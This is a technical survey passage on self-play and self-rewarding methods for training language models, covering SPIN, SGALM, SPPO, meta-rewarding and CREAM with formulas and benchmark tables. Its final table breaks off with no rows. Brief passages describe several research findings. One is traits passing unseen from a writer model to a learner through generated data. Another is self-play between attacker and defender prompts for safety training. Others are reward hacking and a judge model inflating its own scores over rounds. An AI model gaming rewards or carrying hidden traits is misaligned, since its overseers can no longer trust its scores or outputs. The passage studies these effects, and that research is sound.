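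Ordinary alignment work can closely resemble the experiments with cats and numbers. In *Constitutional AI*, one model also writes under instructions and another learns from the text without seeing those instructions, though the transfer is intentional. When a model is trained on its own output, the writer and the learner also share the same base model, which was the condition for transfer in the experiments. The experiments therefore raise the possibility that such training passes on other traits of the writer, which no one chose and no one could find by reading the data.

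A filter that reads one example at a time would find nothing to remove, but comparing models may work better. Schrodi and others, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the trait is passed on through the tokens where teacher and student make different predictions, and that leaving those tokens out of training removes the effect. To make this comparison, a developer needs a copy of the model without the trait.

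## Self-play against earlier versions of the model

Computer programs have learned backgammon and Go by playing against themselves, with the rules of each game determining the winner. Conversation has no such rules, so when a language model competes with an earlier version of itself, its developers must supply another way to decide which answer wins. Some methods always award the win to an answer from a dataset. Others use a classifier that distinguishes real text from generated text, or a separate model of people's preferences. When one copy of a model sets problems for another, a vote, a program or a source document can determine the result.

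### Dataset answers as permanent winners

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN starts from a supervised fine-tuned model and reuses the prompts and answers from that fine-tuning. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates an answer $y'$ to every prompt $x$. Training then makes the dataset's answer $y$ more probable relative to $y'$, and the updated policy generates new answers to replace $y'$ in the next round.

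One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer contains no figures and describes buses as the traditional choice. The starting model gave exact percentages, probably invented, such as 55% for cars. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer no longer included percentages.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

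This is the DPO loss with the previous round's policy as the reference and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the loss always treats the dataset's answer as the preferred one.

Training reaches a natural stopping point when the model writes exactly as the dataset does. $y$ and $y'$ then come from the same distribution, so any change to the policy affects both equally on average, and the average gap between the two terms stays at zero. Because the loss is convex, spreading the gaps around zero can only raise the average loss, so no change to the policy lowers it. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model and the dataset still differ, some change lowers the loss for a suitable $\lambda$.

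They also derive where an ideal update would lead:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

A constructed example with two possible answers shows how $\lambda$ controls the size of each update. The first answer appears 80% of the time in the dataset, and the model initially gives it 20% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, the model reaches 50% after one round, 67% after two and 74% after three. With $\lambda = 1$, it reaches 80% in one round. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it overshoots to 98%, returns to 20% in the next round, and keeps alternating between the two. A model that matches the data will stay there, but it may never reach that point if $\lambda$ is too small. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a larger $\lambda$ as the model gets close.

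SPIN was tested on a 7-billion-parameter version of Zephyr, using 50,000 prompts. The model's average over six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point between them. Two or three passes of ordinary fine-tuning over the data had added less than a point, and a longer first round of SPIN couldn't match the second round. Generating new losing answers therefore improved the model in a way that more training on the same data did not. Compared with DPO trained on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, SPIN had a similar average after one round and a higher one after two.

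Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits how far the model can improve, which fits the shrinking gains. They describe the dataset's answers as human, but the dialogues come from UltraChat, whose makers produced it with OpenAI's models. So in this experiment SPIN was moving a small model towards the style of a larger one.

SPIN also treats every answer the model generates as the losing one. Wu and colleagues object that this penalizes correct solutions whose wording differs from the reference. In theory the penalty is mild, because the ideal update lowers an answer's probability only to its frequency in the data. But when a dataset has only one answer per prompt, other good answers never appear in it, so training keeps lowering their probability for as long as the model produces them.

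### A comparison with the starting model

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, found two faults in SPIN's loss. The signal fades as the model improves. And if the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the two terms cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ for any policy. Such a pair has no effect on training, so it can't hold the model in place, and noise from the remaining pairs determines how the model changes.

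The loss also rewards relative changes in probability, whereas a model generates text according to absolute probability. Suppose training raises the probability of the dataset's answer from 1 in a million to 4 in a million, and lowers that of the model's own answer from 100 in a million to 90. The loss falls, yet the model is still over 20 times as likely to give its old answer. Wang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in nearly half of their samples.

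Their variant, T-SPIN, adds a third answer $y_0$, which the initial model wrote before self-play began:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + \beta \log \sigma\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The first term favours the dataset's answer over the latest generated one, and the second favours the latest generated answer over the initial one. The second term still provides a training signal when the signal from the first has faded. Neither term contains a reference model, so the loss acts directly on the probabilities used in generation. Here $\beta$ is just the weight of the second term, and Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1 after the first round.

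Both methods started from the same Zephyr model and ran for five rounds with 50,000 dataset answers. The averages below cover ten tests. MMLU measures general knowledge and IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Round | SPIN, average | SPIN, MMLU | SPIN, IFEval | T-SPIN, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.56 | 56.90 | 2.76 | 38.56 |
| 1 | 40.07 | 56.25 | 8.12 | 39.75 |
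| 2 | 39.84 | 56.86 | 7.95 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 57.74 | 14.46 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 55.88 | 22.25 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 53.59 | 22.88 | 43.47 |

SPIN's average fell by only half a point after the third round, but its knowledge score fell by four points while its instruction following kept improving. T-SPIN avoided that loss, though its improvement was narrow, with IFEval and grade-school mathematics accounting for 4.3 of the 4.9 points it gained.

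When Wang and colleagues removed the term with $y_0$, the average ended at 41.79 and did not decline in the later rounds. Some of the stability therefore seems to come from dropping the reference model. They also report that T-SPIN with 50,000 examples beat ordinary fine-tuning with 200,000. But these runs started from a Zephyr model already trained on the full 200,000, so the result doesn't show what 50,000 examples could do alone.

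The new term assumes, without outside evidence, that each round's answers are better than the initial model's. If a round introduces a bad habit, the term rewards the habit because it is new, and only the comparison with the dataset counteracts this.

### Telling real text from generated text

SGALM, the method of Wu and colleagues, replaces SPIN's fixed judgment with a learned one. The same model generates and judges examples. Given four examples from the training set, it writes a new question and answer. Under a different prompt, it reads an example and replies with one word, "Real" for human-written text or "Fake" for text written by a language model. The score $D(z)$ of an example $z$ is the probability of "Real" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Real" and "Fake".

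The two jobs pull against each other in the objective

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{data}}\big[\log D(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim G}\big[\log(1 - D(z'))\big],$$

where $G$ stands for the model as writer. Each round has two updates. One trains the model to score real examples high and generated ones low. The other trains it to write examples that score higher, while the scoring stays fixed. This is the design of a generative adversarial network, a method that researchers first used successfully for images.

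Wu and colleagues prove that the game has the right equilibrium. For a given writer, the best possible score is

$$D^*(z) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(z)}{p_{\text{data}}(z) + p_G(z)}.$$

With this score, the writer minimizes $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}}, p_G)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. At equilibrium, the model's output distribution is identical to the dataset's, and every example scores 0.5.

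The proof assumes that the network can represent any distribution and any scoring function it needs, that the probability densities are smooth, and that the updates reach their optimum. To connect writing new examples to answering questions, it also assumes that the model infers the subject from the four examples as Bayesian statistics prescribes.

The trained model was far from this equilibrium. In a sample of 320 generated mathematics problems, the average score fell from 0.96 before training to 0.07 after four rounds, while real problems still scored 0.94. Under the formula for the best score, 0.07 would mean that the model produces such a problem about 13 times as often as it occurs in the dataset. The judge had become much better at detecting generated problems than the writer was at imitating real ones. Wu and colleagues kept training useful by ranking generated examples against one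 another, which works even when all of them look fake.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately for GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MBPP (short Python programs).

| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.95 | 48.04 | 72.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.61 | 51.39 | 71.60 |
| SPIN | 69.29 | 48.85 | 71.21 |
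| SGALM, writing update only | 70.58 | 52.58 | 73.54 |
| SGALM with two separate networks | 72.65 | 51.65 | 76.26 |
| SGALM | 72.71 | 53.02 | 75.10 |

The reported margins of error range from about 1 to 2 points. The gain in mathematics is clear, but the advantage over supervised fine-tuning in science and the gain in programming are less certain. On MBPP, which had only about 120 training examples, two separate networks did better than one.

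The model's scores also worked as a filter. Wu and colleagues generated eight times as many mathematics problems as they needed, kept those the model rated most real, and trained a smaller model on these and the original data. Accuracy was 57.2% with the original data alone and 59.7% with four times as many synthetic problems added. Adding the same number of unfiltered problems in the style of *Self-Instruct* lowered accuracy to 54.3%.

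Human-written text can still be wrong, however. In one of the human-written problems, Jenny jogs to school at 15 miles an hour, and half an hour later Anna drives after her at 45. Anna has to make up 7.5 miles at 30 miles an hour, which takes 15 minutes, but the dataset's solution gives 10 minutes. Before training, the model gave this example a score close to zero, and the training objective rewards raising that score. A dataset of real text ties the judge to what people wrote, including their mistakes. It also gives the judge no reason to prefer a correct generated solution to a wrong one, except where the errors make the wrong one look less human.

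### Preferences that go round in circles

SPIN and SGALM imitate a dataset, but a developer who wants to choose the better of two new answers needs a model of preferences. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one reward, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. Real choices don't always follow this rule. One person may judge one pair of answers by thoroughness and another by friendliness, and a group's majority preferences can form a loop even when each member's preferences are consistent.

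*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) drops the single reward and treats alignment as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each tries to write the answer that a preference model will favour. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If one response beats every other, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. The game differs from reward maximization when preferences form a loop.

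A simple way to look for the equilibrium is to have the policy play against its current self. A response gains probability according to its win rate:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats an answer drawn from the current policy, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The rule resembles the formula for selection with a fixed reward, except that the reward depends on the current policy's answers.

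Take a constructed loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their win rates are

$$\begin{aligned}
A &: 0.5(0.5) + 0.3(0.7) + 0.2(0.3) = 0.52\\
B &: 0.5(0.3) + 0.3(0.5) + 0.2(0.7) = 0.44\\
C &: 0.5(0.7) + 0.3(0.3) + 0.2(0.5) = 0.54
\end{aligned}$$

C is the rarest answer and has the highest win rate, because the policy often gives A, which C beats. At the equilibrium, each answer has a share of one third and wins half the time. The update doesn't reach this equilibrium. With $\eta = 10$, the shares move as follows.

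| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| 3 | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| 6 | 1% | 93% | 5% |

The favourite changes from A to C to B, and each swing is wider than the last. A short calculation explains why. Let $u$ be the equal mixture, and measure the policy's distance from it by KL divergence. One round changes that distance by

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[e^{\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y \succ \pi_t)}\big] - \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

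A policy wins exactly half its games against itself, so this quantity is never negative. It is zero only if all three answers have the same win rate. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it.

The usual convergence theorem guarantees that the average of the policies over all rounds approaches the equilibrium when the steps are small enough, but developers normally release the last model, not the average. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* addresses this with Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the current policy plays against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. In a simplified setting, the final policy converges to the equilibrium of a game that penalizes moving away from the initial model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also proves that the final policy converges for a simple self-play method, but its analysis suggests that the method's stability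 may be limited. It therefore embeds the self-play updates in a more stable procedure, the proximal point method, which restrains how far the solution can move at each stage.

### Self-play with an outside judge

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the win-rate update into a practical method called SPPO. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, five in the experiments, and PairRM, a separate preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them. The share of comparisons that an answer wins is its estimated win rate $\hat{P}$. The loss is

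$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \frac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

SPPO aims to raise the probability of answers that win more than half their comparisons, lower it for those that win less than half, and leave it unchanged for those that win exactly half. Because each answer has its own target, SPPO is less likely than DPO to lower the probability of both answers in a pair.

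SPPO uses self-play without self-evaluation. The policy generates the responses being compared, and PairRM judges them. Because PairRM stays fixed across rounds, it can't pick up the policy's biases, but its own biases still affect the policy in every round.

SPPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and then 28.5% over three rounds. Iterative DPO with the same judge peaked at 24.2% in the second round and fell to 22.3% in the third. SPPO used about 60,000 prompts and no answers or judgments from a stronger language model.

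SPPO resets its reference to the latest policy in each round. *RSPO* (2025) warns that over many rounds this can lead the policy to produce text that a judge as small as PairRM can't evaluate accurately. It proposes an extra penalty for moving away from the original supervised model.

### When the judge is too sure

A judge can also be wrong about ordinary text. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that PairRM often gives one answer a nearly certain win over another with almost the same meaning. SPPO uses these win rates as exact targets, so it trains the policy to separate answers that hardly differ.

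Their correction shrinks the target towards one half according to the similarity $S$ of the two answers, as measured by a separate text-embedding model:

$$\hat{P}_c = \frac{1}{2} + (1 - S)\left(\hat{P} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If PairRM gives an answer a 95% chance of winning and the similarity is 0.9, the target falls to 54.5%. A second term in the loss discourages the policy from forming the same internal representation of the winning and losing answers. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results over three rounds. Language models grade all three benchmarks. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and Arena-Hard reports a win rate on difficult requests.

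| Method and round | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 1 | 31.7% | 8.01 | 31.0% |
| SPPO, 2 | 35.2% | 7.97 | 30.1% |
| SPPO, 3 | 38.8% | 7.93 | 29.8% |
| S-SPPO, 1 | 31.3% | 8.03 | 30.0% |
| S-SPPO, 2 | 37.1% | 8.21 | 30.6% |
| S-SPPO, 3 | 41.0% | 8.22 | 31.5% |

On Llama, SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose steadily while its Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores fell. A developer who watched only AlpacaEval would have missed the declines. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call the 1.2-point drop on Arena-Hard a severe collapse, which seems overstated. On Mistral-7B, the first round of SPPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.51 to 7.21, but the second and third rounds brought gains on all three benchmarks. The direction of the difference on Llama is still consistent with the explanation Chen, Zhu and colleagues give.

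A judge shouldn't always be unsure when two responses are similar in meaning. Two solutions to an equation can be identical except for the final number, which is right in only one of them. The similarity correction would weaken the judge's preference in this case, even though a confident preference is justified.

### Easier prompts, better results

The choice of prompts also affects self-play. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each prompt, scored them with an external reward model, and treated a low average score as a sign that the prompt was difficult. They then trained on different sets of prompts, using DPO on the best and worst of five answers. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, corrected for length.

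| Training prompts | Tülu 3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Equal number of easier prompts | 29.5% | 28.6% |
| All | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 27.9% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 31.4% |

Training on the easiest 30% of prompts worked better than training on the full set. For the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hardest quarter of prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, almost as high as the 34.8% from the easier prompts.

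Xiao and colleagues tried three ways to make training on the hard prompts work: moving from easy to hard prompts during training, picking the best of 20 answers, and using winning answers from a model with 70 billion parameters. None helped, and they conclude that the obstacle is the policy's own capacity. Their results don't rule out another explanation, that a reward model may also rank answers less reliably when all of them are poor. They chose the 30% cut-off by its results on AlpacaEval, and the gains over the full set were smaller on Arena-Hard, at 1.3 and 1.9 points. Dropping hard prompts also gives the model less practice on the requests it handles worst, a drawback that an average win rate can hide.

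### Attackers and defenders

In the methods above, both players answer the same prompt. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) instead gives them opposing roles for safety training. The same model plays both roles, writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers as the attacker and responding to them as the defender. A separate model judges the outcome, and reinforcement learning improves both roles together.

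A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once the defender has learned to handle it, whereas an attacker that trains alongside the defender has to find new ones. In the paper's experiments, training the two together produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a frozen defender. It also produced defenders that resisted attacks better than those trained against a frozen attacker.

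A defender could win every game by refusing every request, so its training must also include harmless requests that it has to answer. If the judge doesn't recognize some kind of harmful answer, attacks that produce it count as failures, and the defender learns nothing from them.

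## Models that score their own answers

PairRM and the other outside judges used in self-play stay fixed while the policy trains. In self-rewarding training, the policy scores its own answers, so every update changes the judge too. Learning to follow instructions better could also make the model a better judge, because grading an answer means following an instruction. But scoring errors can also carry over from one round to the next.

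Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that a reward model fitted to human preferences and then frozen limits training, because its quality depends on what people can judge and it cannot improve alongside the policy.

### One model as writer and judge

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a pre-trained model from Meta, on 3,200 top-ranked human answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They used Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

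Open Assistant contains rankings but no written judgments, so a version of Llama 2 trained only on the 3,200 answers wrote a short justification and a score out of five for other ranked answers. The researchers kept its judgments only where the scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also dropped some of the judgments that gave a 4, because that was the most common score.

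The judging prompt gives an answer up to five points, for relevance, for covering much of the question, for answering its basic elements usefully, for being clear, well organized and written in the voice of an AI assistant, and for expert, engaging quality. No point is specifically for correctness. The prompt's format made a large difference. Before any training on judging examples, the model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as humans 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with a prompt that describes five levels of quality and asks for one of them.

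Each round of self-rewarding has four steps.

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that stays fixed, writes new prompts in the manner of *Self-Instruct*.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy scores each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's reward.
4. DPO trains the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. If all four answers tie, the prompt goes unused.

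Yuan and colleagues report results for three models, but only two of them learned from self-assigned scores. The first model, M1, learned from the human data alone. M1 then scored its own answers to produce the 3,964 pairs that trained M2, and M2 did the same to produce the 6,942 pairs that trained M3.

Two outside models also took part. Llama 2-Chat helped with prompts, mainly for convenience, since M1, M2 and M3 each wrote usable prompts in all 30 cases of a small test. Anthropic's Claude 2 had more influence on the result. After every 200 training steps, it compared the policy's latest answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint, and the researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop. Using an outside judge guarded against training for too long, which produced reward hacking in *Constitutional AI*.

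The model improved only when it trained on the losing answers as well as the winning ones. When the researchers instead added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the ordinary fine-tuning data, the model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

### Higher win rates and longer answers

GPT-4 graded the answers for AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The other tests in the table have answer keys, except for the comparison with human rankings.

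| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Pairs ranked in the human order | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| MMLU | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.19%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). But its answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and model judges tend to favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They reported only win rates that weren't adjusted for length, so it's impossible to tell how much.

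The researchers also compared each model's answers to 50 instructions with the baseline's themselves, without knowing which was which, and took the majority of three votes. The advantage over the baseline grew from M1 to M3, as it had in GPT-4's judgments. This makes it less likely that the gain came from a quirk of GPT-4. But 50 instructions is a small sample, the judges had developed the method, and people may also favour longer answers.

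Scores fell in both self-rewarding rounds on seven of the nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest drop was 5.8 points, on the easier version of ARC. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained and say some decline is unsurprising, because the training prompts had little to do with these tests. Even on AlpacaEval, the method didn't improve mathematics and logical reasoning. They conclude that the method mainly helps the model make better use of what it already knows.

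The most novel claim is that the judge improved along with the policy, but most of that improvement came before any self-rewarding. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the researchers added judging examples filtered using human rankings, and by another 3 points over the two self-rewarding rounds. In a version without those examples, the judge's scores converged on 4. The resulting ties left only 541 pairs for the first round and 429 for the second, and the models trained on them lagged far behind M2 and M3, which had the judging examples.

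The agreement test also used answers written by people. During training, the judge compares the model's own answers, which may be harder to tell apart and which a model may favour for their familiar style.

GPT-4 and the researchers preferred the answers a large model gave after two rounds of training on its own scores, which suggests those scores can contain useful information. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains continue or errors build up, because a small error may take several rounds to become visible. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off. They tested only one model and one set-up, and left safety and reward hacking to later work.

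### Judging the judgments

Self-rewarding doesn't train the judge directly after the initial fine-tuning, so any later improvement in judging is a side effect of training the model to write better answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds direct training for the judge by also using the model as a meta-judge, which reads two of the model's own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

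The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the judging examples from the original experiment, then ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to every prompt and judged each answer 11 times.

To train the judge, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most, since the judge's uncertainty was highest there. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. To correct for its preference for whichever judgment came first, the researchers weighted each win by how often the judgment in the other position won. If the first judgment won 70% of the time, for example, a win from first place counted 0.3 and a win from second place counted 0.7. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins, which gave each judgment a single score, and used DPO to make the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring judgment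 relative to the lowest.

The method also counteracts the judge's preference for length. The winner is the shortest answer among those with scores near the top, and the loser is the longest among those near the bottom. A tolerance $\rho$ sets how near the scores must be, as a fraction of the range between the highest and lowest scores. If a prompt's scores range from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, any answer scoring 4.2 or more can win, and any scoring 3.8 or less can lose.

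The researchers gave ordinary self-rewarding the same kind of length control for comparison. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for length.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2.0, with meta-judge | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
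| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

These gains are better evidence for self-rewarding than the original gains, because answers stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout. Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from self-rewarding with length control, which added 10 points, while the meta-judge added about 4 more. On Arena-Hard, the two methods finished 1.8 points apart, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

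The meta-judge developed a strong bias toward higher scores after a single round of training. When two judgments gave different scores, the one with the higher score won 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. When both gave the same score, the meta-judge chose whichever came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

The judge's average score for answers written by the original Llama model also rose, from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The policy's progress can't explain this, since the policy didn't write those answers. More likely, the roles reinforced each other. Generous judgments won somewhat more often at first, so training made the model more generous. The same model then compared the next set of judgments and favoured generous ones even more.

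This is a direct measurement of bias accumulation, which happened quickly. As scores approached the maximum, the judge became less able to tell good answers from better ones. It partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers. The researchers trained the judge in the first two rounds and only the model's answers in the last two.

Evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. After four rounds, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 answer pairs for which GPT-4 had a clear preference, compared with 53.0% for ordinary self-rewarding and 56.0% for the original Llama model. In a second test, each judge chose the best and worst of seven answers. GPT-4 ranked those two the same way about equally often for the final judges, at 64.5% with the meta-judge and 64.4% without it. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the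 later rounds didn't sustain the gain.

### Pairs with a known loser

A model that checks its own judgments may repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on pairs of answers constructed so that one was very likely to be worse. They did not train a policy with the resulting judge, so their results concern only the quality of its judgments.

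"Self-Taught Evaluators" began with 20,582 reasoning questions that people had put to chatbots. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, wrote a good answer to each question, then changed the question slightly and wrote a good answer to the new version. For example, the original question might be how to remove a wine stain from a wool carpet, and the changed one how to remove it from a marble worktop. The answer about marble is fluent and detailed, but it doesn't answer the original question, so it should lose to the answer about carpet.

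The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote up to 15 judgments of each pair, explaining its reasoning before choosing a winner. The researchers kept one judgment that reached the expected verdict and discarded the pair if none did. They fine-tuned Llama on the judgments they kept, then used the new model to write the next set. In the first round, Mixtral wrote the judgments instead.

Every round of fine-tuning started from the original Llama weights, unlike in self-rewarding, where each round builds on the previous round's weights. A bad round could still affect the next one through the judgments it produced.

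RewardBench measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers. MT-Bench also includes human judgments that can be compared with a judge's.

| Round | RewardBench | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4 | 77.8% |
| 1 | 83.9 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 86.0 | 78.7% |
| 3 | 87.5 | 78.9% |
| 4 | 87.7 | 77.5% |
| 5 | 88.3 | 78.9% |

The final RewardBench score rises to 88.7 when the judge's answer is the majority of 32 judgments. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also trained the same starting model on human preference labels instead, again over several rounds, and that model scored 87.0. Constructed pairs can therefore work about as well as human labels, at least on this benchmark.

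Most of the gain of nearly 13 points on RewardBench came in the first round, and it varied by category. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on difficult chat questions and from 69.2% to 91.5% on safety, but only from 78.5% to 81.0% on reasoning, even though all the training questions came from that category. Agreement with people on MT-Bench hardly changed, perhaps because there was little room for improvement, since GPT-4 scored 79.1% on the same test. On HelpSteer2, a third dataset of human preferences, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The RewardBench gain therefore overstates how much closer the judge came to human preferences in general.

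The researchers fix the expected verdict before the judge reads the pair, so favouring long answers or giving generous scores doesn't help the judge unless those features happen to go with the expected winner. A model that judges its own judgments lacks this protection. The expected verdict can still be wrong, because an answer to the changed question may also suit the original one. The pairs also mainly teach the judge to notice when an answer addresses the wrong question, so it may still miss a factual error in an answer to the right one.

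### Forced choices between similar answers

Smaller models have more trouble with self-rewarding. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested it on versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with about 7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the original model. When Llama-3 used a judging prompt to grade its own answers, its average on five tests fell from 80.2 to 77.6 in the first round. The researchers concluded that models this size can't grade reliably when prompted to.

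They therefore took the scores from the policy's probabilities. If $\pi_0$ is the initial model, the score of an answer is

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

This score is the logarithm of the ratio in the DPO loss, with the initial model as the reference. An answer whose probability has risen from 1 in a billion to 3 in a billion scores 1.1, while one that has risen from 50 to 60 in a billion scores only 0.18.

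Such a score is convenient but circular, because it ranks answers by how much earlier training favoured them. DPO then favours the top-ranked answer even more, which tends to raise that answer's score in the next round.

Wang, He and colleagues blame overconfident labels on answers that are about equally good, a problem like the one S-SPPO addresses. In self-rewarding, the policy also uses what it learns from these labels to label the next round. Random choices, which ruined Gemma's win rate when it trained on them in the SAO experiments, are an extreme case of such labels.

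### Comparing one round with the last

CREAM, short for Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model, makes the labels less certain when the judge seems unreliable. It checks reliability without an outside judge by comparing the current model's ranking with the one the previous round's model would have given, assuming that unreliable rankings will change from one round to the next.

For each prompt, the policy writes five answers, which form ten pairs. Both models rank the answers, and $\tau$ is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they order differently, divided by ten. The consistency rate $C$ is the average of $(\tau + 1)/2$ over all prompts, which equals the share of pairs on which the two models agree. If they agree on eight of the ten pairs for every prompt, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average.

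As in the original method, the highest-ranked answer $y^+$ and the lowest-ranked answer $y^-$ form the training pair. Let $g$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, with $y^+$ as the winner. CREAM's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CREAM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,C \log \sigma(g) + (1-C)\log \sigma(-g)\,\big].$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, and the second is DPO with the winner and loser swapped. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(g) = C$. If $C$ is 0.8, the loss trains the policy toward an 80% preference for $y^+$ and penalizes it for going further. If $C$ is 0.5, the loss trains the policy toward no preference. At $C = 1$, the loss becomes ordinary DPO, which always rewards a wider gap.

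The table shows average accuracy over five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. These tests have answer keys, so the results don't depend on a judge's preferences. The training prompts included questions from the tests' training sets, without the answers.

| Round | Llama-3, self-rewarding | Llama-3, CREAM | Llama-2, self-rewarding | Llama-2, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
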